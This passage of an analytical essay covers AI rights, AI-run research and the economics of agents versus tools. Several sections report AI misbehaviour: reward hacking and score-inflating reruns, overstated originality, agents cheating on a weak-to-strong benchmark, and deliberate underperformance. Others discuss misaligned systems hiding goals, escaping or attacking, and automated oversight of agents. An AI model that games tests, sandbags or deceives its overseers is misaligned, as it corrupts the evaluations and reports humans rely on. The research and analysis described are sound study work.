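| 5 percentage points | 15 | 25 |
| 10 percentage points | 7 | 14 |

If AI systems take a share *s* of output, output has to be 1/(1 − *s*) times as large as it would be with owned AI for humans to have the same income. A share of 90% would require an economy ten times as large, which takes about 120 years with two percentage points of extra growth. The faster growth also has to last. If it ended after 20 years, the economy would be 47% larger than with owned AI, and at a share of 50%, humans would have about 73% of the income they could have had.

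The Russian evidence fits this calculation poorly. Salib and Goldstein cite a GDP increase of nearly 18% from the end of serfdom. If AI systems took half of output, a one-time gain of 18% would leave humans with 59% of the original output, and waiting longer would not help. Humans would come out ahead only if AI systems took less than about 15%. In Salib and Goldstein's example, what the freed workers consume is a cost to everyone else, but in Russia the freed workers' own welfare counted as part of the gain. They ate better, and men from former serf families who were born after emancipation grew an estimated 1.35 cm taller.

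The argument is much stronger if free AI systems would cause explosive growth and owned ones would not. With growth of 30% a year instead of 3%, humans would catch up in about three years. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a lack of pay would stop AI systems from doing useful research, and owned systems have already made discoveries without pay.

Salib and Goldstein would address inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems hold them. But a heavy tax on AI earnings would also reduce the incentive that AI rights are meant to create. If companies own the AI, most of the output would go to them first, so many people might depend on redistribution either way.

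### Training instead of wages

Employers pay people partly because they cannot change what people want, whereas AI developers can try to change what a model wants through training. Arbel and colleagues describe a method that rewards a model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model learns to backtrack from dead ends and keep going until it succeeds. They write that models trained this way become "not merely *able* to optimize over time, but *inclined* to".

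If training produces that much persistence, a wage may add little. But such training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and shirking is also easiest to detect on those tasks. On other tasks, a model might learn to produce work that only looks good, or develop goals that its developer did not intend. Researchers have found that some models deliberately underperform when this serves a goal. Even then, pay would help only if the model wanted something that money could buy and trusted that it could keep what it earned.

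The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson had a similar dispute about *ems*, imagined computer copies of scanned human brains. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argued that owners would select docile minds and learn exactly what each could do. They could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them extreme incentives to excel and record the results, then demand the same performance from every other copy under threat of torture.

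Hanson's reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *The Future of Slavery*, reviews the economics of slavery. Like Rihll's work on ancient slavery, it finds that owners used close control and pain for simple tasks but relied more on rewards for complex ones. Some owners let slaves choose their jobs in return for a fixed payment or a share of their earnings. Hanson expects that most future jobs will be complex and that motivation and sabotage will matter more, so full control would suit only a few.

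Hanson's evidence applies less well to today's AI models than to ems. An em would inherit human motives from the person scanned, while developers shape a model's motives during training. Caplan's argument also has a weakness, because testing copies reveals their true ability only if they do their best. A misaligned model that expected its developer to use its score against later copies would have a reason to underperform.

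### Workers who can be copied

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson also gives a reason to think that ownership may matter less than either side supposes. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that there is no point in enslaving people unless a free worker's wage is well above the cost of keeping a worker alive. On this account, Russia introduced serfdom because rich new farmland had made labour scarce and wages threatened to rise, which gave landowners a reason to tie peasants down.

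If running an em costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, owning one yields $90 a year, which is a strong temptation to make hidden copies and force them to work. But if anyone can make more copies, competition should push the wage down towards $10. A free em would then earn only enough to keep running, and an owner would gain almost nothing by enslaving it.

This is consistent with Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which machines at first raise human wages but can eventually make them fall as fast as computer prices. When asked whether his results assumed that the machines were slaves, Hanson (1998) replied in an email that the results would be the same either way. But the model cannot settle the dispute with Salib and Goldstein, who argue that freedom would change how hard the machines work and what they invent.

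Low wages would weaken part of this argument. A system that earns $11 a year and pays $10 for computing has $1 left to spend on its own goals, which is a small reward for extra effort. The reward for an invention could be larger, because a patent or trade secret can bring in money even when ordinary work pays little. Property rights might therefore encourage innovation more than routine work.

Cheap copying also affects what humans can earn. In a discussion of the legal article *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply pointed to *comparative advantage*, the principle that even if AI systems outperform humans at every task, they may gain by leaving humans the tasks where their lead is smallest. This gives them a reason to trade but does not guarantee humans a decent wage.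 *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter on the economics of AGI, concludes that wages will converge to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and that labour's share of income will fall towards zero as computing power drives growth. Whoever owns that computing power would then receive much of the income, whether or not the AI systems running on it were free.

### Freedom, deception and control

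Supporters of AI freedom argue that it would also make misaligned systems more honest. A system that expects its owner to retrain or delete it has a reason to hide its goals and try to escape. If it could own property, it could pursue many of those goals openly. For example, a system of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them, which would be safer for it than stealing them. Developers would find it easier to study systems that revealed their goals and to trust them with important work.

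Salib and Goldstein make a related argument with game theory. They find that under current law, humans and misaligned AGI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. A promise of peace would not solve this, because no court could enforce it after one side had won. But contracts for ordinary goods and services are small enough to enforce, and repeated trade gives each side something to lose by attacking. In a made-up example, an attack has an expected gain of 60, while peaceful trade yields 5 a year for 20 years. Ignoring interest, trade is worth 100, so it is the better choice.

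Critics reply that a capable system without human-like motives will look for ways around any law. A system that owned property might still profit from secretly starting a pandemic, since it cannot fall ill. Most people never consider such crimes because they care about social norms, but an AI system might follow rules only when it expected to be caught breaking them. Supporters answer that people with very different aims already cooperate under good institutions, and that most goals do not require harming anyone. In the hypothetical case, though, a system would attack if it valued victory at more than 100, so the outcome depends on how powerful the system becomes as well as on its rights.

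Some AI safety researchers favour a compromise in which companies pay AI systems but also restrict what they can do, much as a bank pays its tellers and still guards against theft. This would give the systems an incentive without full legal independence. Supporters of rights object that a system has no reason to trust a payment that its owner can cancel. But governments can take away rights too, so legal protection would make the promise more credible but not certain.

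### Who would pay to build a free AI system

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) defends human ownership of autonomous AI partly on economic grounds. When nobody is sure who owns something, it is hard to sell or borrow against, and people neglect it or leave it idle. However, a law stating clearly that an AI system owned itself would also remove this uncertainty. Recovering the cost of training is a harder problem, because a developer has little reason to train an expensive system that will then keep its own earnings.

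Salib and Goldstein suggest giving developers a share of the system's earnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a year after paying for computing. An owner would recover the cost in five years, while a developer with a 25% share would need 20. If freedom made the system more productive and raised its earnings to $300 million a year, the developer would still need about 13 years. To match the owner's $200 million a year, the developer would need two-thirds of the earnings, leaving a third for the system.

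With these figures, the developer could sell the system its freedom for $250 million a year and both would be better off, so no one would have to force the developer to free it. But under current law, an AI system cannot own the money or sign the agreement. Legal rights could therefore increase investment in legally independent AI even if freeing a system remained voluntary, provided that freedom really raised the system's earnings.

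Slave owners could have made similar bargains, and some did. Many did not, and Hanson infers that slavery was sometimes more profitable for them, even after the costs of supervision and poor motivation. Enslaved people might also have been unable to borrow the purchase price. AI companies might refuse such bargains because a freed system could work for a rival, which would reduce the company's income from the copies it still owned.

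## What owned AI systems have invented, and whether they can build safer ones

Salib and Goldstein predict that AI systems that own nothing will invent little. Slavery and serfdom offer only indirect evidence, because owners seldom used slaves or serfs as inventors. AI companies do use their systems as researchers, and in 2026 this work produced a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

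### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the speed can become infinite.

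The main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is pressure, ν is viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. According to Scientific American, most experts leave out f because they assume it makes no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might. A mathematician can design a flow that reaches infinite speed and then work out what force would produce it. The difficulty is that the prize problem requires a smooth force, and theirs was not smooth. In the agents' solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

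On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, OpenAI's researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem, including the versions of Navier–Stokes with an external force, and added some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this result and passed the most useful ideas between groups. After the agents had a proof, another model took 17 hours to put it into a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

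The labour was cheap for the amount of work done. The agents produced 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) on all the problems, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours at about $7 an hour.

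### Who deserves the credit

Humans chose the problem, decided where to send the agents and supplied the earlier mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. So did a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on the approach with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. In August they proved that a fluid without viscosity can reach infinite speed under a smooth force, and they released the proof 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

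According to Quanta, Buckmaster's statement suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to work the pair had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there, human or AI, saw that work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were first to prove their own result.

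If the pair's drafts influenced the model, humans deserve more of the credit. Even so, unpaid systems owned by their developer produced a proof that no human had found, which is strong evidence against the claim that such systems cannot innovate. It does not test the weaker claim that they would innovate more if they were free, because nobody has tried a paid system on the same problem.

The dispute also suggests that ownership of AI systems can disadvantage human inventors. A mathematician who fears that an AI company will use an idea first has less reason to develop it with that company's models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes this as a core question of trust for AI-assisted science.

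### Research that is harder to check

AI systems have also sped up the search for security flaws. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts 39 flaws disclosed in the encryption software OpenSSL by early August 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. AI systems demonstrably found 18 of the 39. The survey found no clear acceleration in chess engines, in software for solving optimisation problems or in the training of small neural networks. It also warns that a simple prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

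*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can invent a new way to train AI. The research group Epoch AI chose as the benchmark a recent human invention called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on specialised training chips and had to beat a strong existing method by as much as SDPO did.

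By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from disallowed reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Fable achieved 2%, according to Owen's (2026) full report, and Owen and Bye count this as a failure to improve. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were.

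Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. They still did not fully match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

A second test used questions with no single score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

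The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors'. Their judgement was much worse. They dropped promising ideas after tests on tiny datasets, and one stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the reasons that the human graders later gave, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

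The scores are only a rough guide, because they cover just two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses. But the models date from mid-2026, and their successors may already do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

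A lack of pay cannot by itself explain why the Navier–Stokes project succeeded and the others failed, because the agents were unpaid in all of them. The Navier–Stokes agents had a stronger model, a budget thousands of times larger and a question whose answer a computer could check. Both agents in the main runs left more than half of their model budget unspent, which looks like the shirking that Salib and Goldstein expect from unpaid workers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results. The models in Epoch AI's test, however, knew that their reruns would inflate their scores. That is a problem of motive, but paying for high scores would probably make it worse.

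### An AI trial in safety research

Plentiful AI workers can change the cost of developing a technology as well as its value. In Acemoglu's labour-saving example, extra labour lowers the chosen level of technology from 0.80 to 0.75. If the extra workers also do research that cuts the cost of any level of technology by 10%, the chosen level becomes 0.75 divided by 0.9, or about 0.83. A cut of just over 6% is enough to cancel the original effect. Cheap AI labour could therefore increase investment even in a safer design that reduces the demand for agents, if AI systems can do the research that design needs.

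Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this kind of research. Their problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

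The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% would then score 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% would score 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after another five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because two people working eight-hour days would have put in only 112 hours, and the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit.

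Unlimited scoring makes it easier to find a method that works on only one test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, so it did not depend entirely on the original data. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

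The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic concludes that people still need to inspect results and methods, and that designing good tests could become harder than producing ideas.

One of Kirgis and colleagues' two questions also concerned safety. It came from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others on the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. One minor finding by the agent did interest the human authors. Training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, though training on the harmful answers themselves can.

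The table compares the safety trials with the other two. Costs for the middle two rows leave out the computing for experiments.

| Research task | Human result | AI result | Cost of the AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: train a strong model with a weak teacher | 0.23 | 0.97 | About $18,000 |
| Safety: understand and control model personas | Conference submission | 2 out of 6 | Just over a third of $3,000 |
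| General: detect when data in a table has changed in kind | Conference submission | 1 out of 6 | About 40% of $3,000 |
| Capability: invent a training method | SDPO's gain (100%) | 15% and 2% | 3,000 chip-hours per model |

The agents did far better on the safety problem with a numerical score than on the one where they had to decide what counted as an answer. A score alone was not enough for success, since Epoch AI's task had one too. But the difference still matters because, as Anthropic notes, safety research more often involves questions that are hard to score.

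### Where companies send their AI researchers

Cheaper research makes AI safer relative to its capabilities only if developers direct enough of that research to safety and can check the results. Otherwise, cheap AI labour may produce more capable systems faster than it produces ways to make them safe.

The best evidence on how AI assistance affects research inside a company comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

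Other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) nevertheless concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

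Figures on how companies divide research between safety and capability are rare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development, while AI-driven research used about 12%. These categories can overlap, so the figures do not show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a safety researcher may need less of it than someone training a large model.

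If safety made up 6% of Anthropic's research effort, other research would receive about 16 times as much. If AI doubled the output of both, the company would do twice as much safety research, but the ratio would stay the same. If AI doubled the output of other research but increased safety output by only half, the ratio would widen to about 21 to 1. Safety's share of effort would then have to rise from 6% to about 8% to restore the original ratio.

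The second case is plausible if AI helps most with well-defined tasks and safety has fewer of them. The need for checking widens the gap further. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, a graded paper cost little more than $1,000 in model use but took experts days to review. If a company cannot find more reviewers, running more agents may produce more unreviewed safety papers without producing more findings it can trust.

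Commercial pressure also favours research on capability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to rivals without such AI. But the division of research could change. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated to slow development.

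## What developers gain by building agents instead of tools

The 10,000 agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result worked for 88 hours, and no team of people could have approved every step they took. Tool AI, which leaves the action to people, would have been far slower. Writers on AI risk have debated since at least 2012 whether developers generally have strong reasons to build agents, or could offer tools that are nearly as useful and much safer.

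### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell when it reviewed the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute for assuming that AGI would be an agent with a goal to maximise. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

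Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by working out which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. In most software, programmers can separate these two steps and leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought that an AGI built this way could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". It would have no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and people could inspect its reasoning before acting.

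He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, so they would not use the institute's safety theories either, and the remedy was to stop them. In this reply he treated anyone who builds an agent as reckless and left out the more ordinary motive of selling to customers who want a job done.

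### The time of the person in the loop

That motive is central to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply by the independent researcher Gwern, who argues that people want to arrive without having to drive, rather than to be given good directions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make the same point in economic terms. They call demand for agents "derived demand", because people want the result, such as a well-priced gas grill, and not the experience of using the software. People will use an agent if its time costs less than theirs or if it does the job better. An agent can also ask dozens of suppliers for quotes and keep trying after repeated failures, so people will hand over tasks they would never have bothered to do themselves.

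Human approval takes time, and it takes up a larger share of the total as the AI gets faster. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, of which the AI works for five and a person spends five checking the result. If the AI becomes so fast that its part takes no time at all, the task still takes five minutes, so output at most doubles. In general, if checking takes a share *h* of the original time and the AI becomes *k* times faster, output rises by a factor of

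1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on human checks | Output if the AI is 10 times faster | Limit, however fast the AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Gwern's example is automated share trading, where a firm whose software waited for a person would lose to rivals whose software did not.

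Copying the AI does not remove the limit. A person who spends five minutes on each task can approve 12 an hour, whether the company runs two agents or two thousand. Cheap AI labour thus makes human attention the scarce input, and the Habakkuk hypothesis predicts that companies will look for ways to save it. Acemoglu's theorem also implies that plentiful AI labour should encourage investment in operational autonomy, because autonomy makes an extra agent useful even when nobody has time to approve its work.

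The argument is weaker if human checks improve the work enough to justify the delay. Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, to show how that benefit can disappear. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A person may remain useful for much longer in work where the AI can misunderstand what the customer wants.

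### Wiener's warning about slow control

The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the same difference in speed as a danger. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy. A person who checks everything slows the machine down, but may not understand what it is doing if they try to keep up with it.

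Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave who obeys and is intelligent enough to help, and Wiener thought these wishes conflicted: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had in practice controlled their less intelligent Roman masters.

He gave no other evidence for this, and developers, unlike slave owners, can try to train their systems to obey. A milder claim is easier to defend, which is that an owner who wants the benefit of a worker's judgement has to let the worker use it, as Roman owners did with skilled slaves. An AI system that waits for permission at every step is easier to control but less useful.

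### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. For example, suppose a component fails above a certain temperature and an engineer can test it at any of 1,000 settings. If the engineer has to choose all the tests in advance, it takes all 1,000 to be sure of finding the exact limit, but if they can choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes only ten tests.

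Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes the agent has learned when acting does not help. The argument is also about performance, not safety, since an agent can do harm that a tool cannot.

Karnofsky had already answered part of this argument. A tool could recommend what data to collect and explain why, and a person could then collect it. In the temperature example, the tool would recommend a new setting after each test, and the engineer would run the next one. This would still take ten tests instead of 1,000, so most of the advantage remains, and the only drawback is that the engineer has to spend time running them. Karnofsky also suggested letting a tool collect data without review once experience had shown that a particular review was unnecessary.

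Many of Gwern's examples also involve no action in the outside world. A neural network can choose which parts of an image to process in detail, or which examples to train on next. A developer could use such methods in training and still sell a product that only answers questions.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the argument about learning in a different way. He sees tools and agents as specialised for different jobs rather than as competitors. In his view, most of an AI system's intelligence comes from predicting huge amounts of existing text, since a system could not take trillions of learning steps if it had to act and wait for a result each time. He estimated that this training used 99.9% of the computing power that went into GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and that a thin extra layer turned the result into a chatbot. The share is probably lower for newer models, because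 developers have added much more training by trial and error.

Barak accepts that people will build agents and does not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits. Developers may find agents hard to resist because adding the agent layer costs so little. If, as he estimates, 99.9% of the computing goes into a predictor that could serve as a tool, the agent layer increases the cost by about a thousandth, and even a small rise in sales would pay for it. But his view implies that a system could be highly intelligent without being an agent, which is the hope behind Scientist AI, a design that donors are funding.

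### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study published by the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate how much an economy would gain from agents. It models two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045, a Tool World where AI only assists people and an Agent World where it can replace them.

Both worlds use the production formula

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

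where Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and L is labour. In Tool World, L is the number of human workers. In Agent World, it is the number of human workers plus ω times the number of agents, where ω is how many human workers one agent can replace. If there are as many agents as people and ω is 1, L doubles and output rises by 57%. If ω is 10, output is nearly five times as high.

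| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces goods and services | Humans | Humans and agents, each agent equal to 1–10 people |
| Who does research | Humans, whom AI makes 10–90% more productive | Humans and agents, each agent equal to 1–20 people |
| What limits the number of workers | Human population | Computing power |

Research raises A, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has and how many agents each unit can run. The model assumes that society invests between 0.3% and 10% of output in this equipment each year, and that the equipment's price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling prices can also make the number of agents grow faster than the amount of equipment.

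Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's, by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP is on average 3.55 times Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise this average, and in some of them Agent World ends up hundreds of times larger or more. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years.

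Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents are inefficient and short of computing power. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can run. The share of output invested in computing and the agents' research ability also matter a good deal. Sytsma calls the number of agents per unit of computing highly speculative and lets it vary a thousandfold, which is probably one reason it explains so much of the difference between runs.

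Runs in which agents make up at least 90% of researchers have much faster growth by 2045 than the others, while those with less than 25% gain little. Sytsma takes this as a sign that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But a high share of agents in the model results from plentiful computing and efficient agents, not from anyone's choice, and these conditions also raise growth in other ways.

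### What the RAND model assumes

Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage "unsurprising", because human population growth limits Tool World in the model but not Agent World. The model also assumes that tools make researchers more productive but do not directly help other workers, such as accountants or nurses. By the model's formula, a tool that made every worker 50% more productive would raise output by about 30%, ten times the average gain in Tool World.

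By contrast, the assumptions about Agent World are all favourable. Its agents are safe, do what people want, and can replace humans in any job without causing unemployment or unrest. The model also has no explicit limit on energy. Sytsma notes that studies of existing AI suggest it works better alongside people than as a replacement for them, which is closer to Tool World.

The results therefore measure how strong the incentive to build agents would be if agents were safe and could replace people, and are not a forecast of growth. Under these assumptions, the incentive is very large. If agents can start to multiply one year earlier, the median gain is worth 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% for each month earlier. To make up for its slower growth, Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP in 2025. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if tools would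 prevent a catastrophe.

These are gains to the whole economy. A developer would receive only part of them, just as it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### What developers sold in 2026

Developers have mostly chosen to build agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, written by critics of the industry, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Use of coding agents has grown. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled from late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

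Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public measurements of how independently these agents work. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and that median hardly changed over several months. But the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

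The increase was gradual across model releases, so better models alone probably do not explain it. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Running time is a rough measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

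People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| Claude Code users | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but stepped in more often while the agent was working. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike unattended agents stop using the product early. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

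People still supervise much of the work done by software that customers build on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. A Claude model made these judgements and could not see every safeguard, so the figures are approximate.

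In 2026 developers began replacing human approval with automated checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often when a second agent reviews its actions. Anthropic introduced a similar feature as an opt-in preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and in August made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic advertises "longer-running autonomous work" in its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a post of the same name, Simon Willison (2026) reports that staff told him almost everyone at the company uses the feature.

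Products also increasingly work without a person starting each task. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes systems that work through a list of jobs and call on a person only when something fails. By November, Anthropic was explaining to customers how to build agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act (*Building always-on agents*, 2026).

These products are still far from Agent World. The driverless-vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Adobe's agents build and check web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the results. People at both companies no longer approve each step, but they do approve the finished work, so human attention still limits how many agents are worth running.

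### Whether control slows autonomy or helps to sell it

An owner's control over an AI system can limit or increase its operational autonomy. If a person has to approve every step, the agent can do only as much as that person has time to review. Restricting which files the agent can change, or having another model check its commands, takes little human time and makes it less risky to leave the agent unattended.

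In an invented example, an agent saves a company $20 on each task, but one task in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the company $30,000. A person can check each task for $15 and catches 95% of these failures, while a second model can check it for $1 and catches 90%.

| Per task | No check | Person checks | Second model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $15 | $1 |
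| Expected loss from failures | $30 | $1.50 | $3 |
| Net gain | −$10 | $3.50 | $16 |

The company should not use the agent at all without a check, but adding an automated one makes unattended work the best choice. Control therefore makes autonomy worth buying in this case, although the most profitable check allows twice the losses of the safest one.

Developers' 2026 releases are consistent with this. According to the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all let their coding agents run unattended for longer in the same week of August, and each also added a prompt that limits what the agent can do without the user's trust. Garner Health made Anthropic's automated checks the default for all 550 of its employees, and it might not have made an unchecked agent the default.

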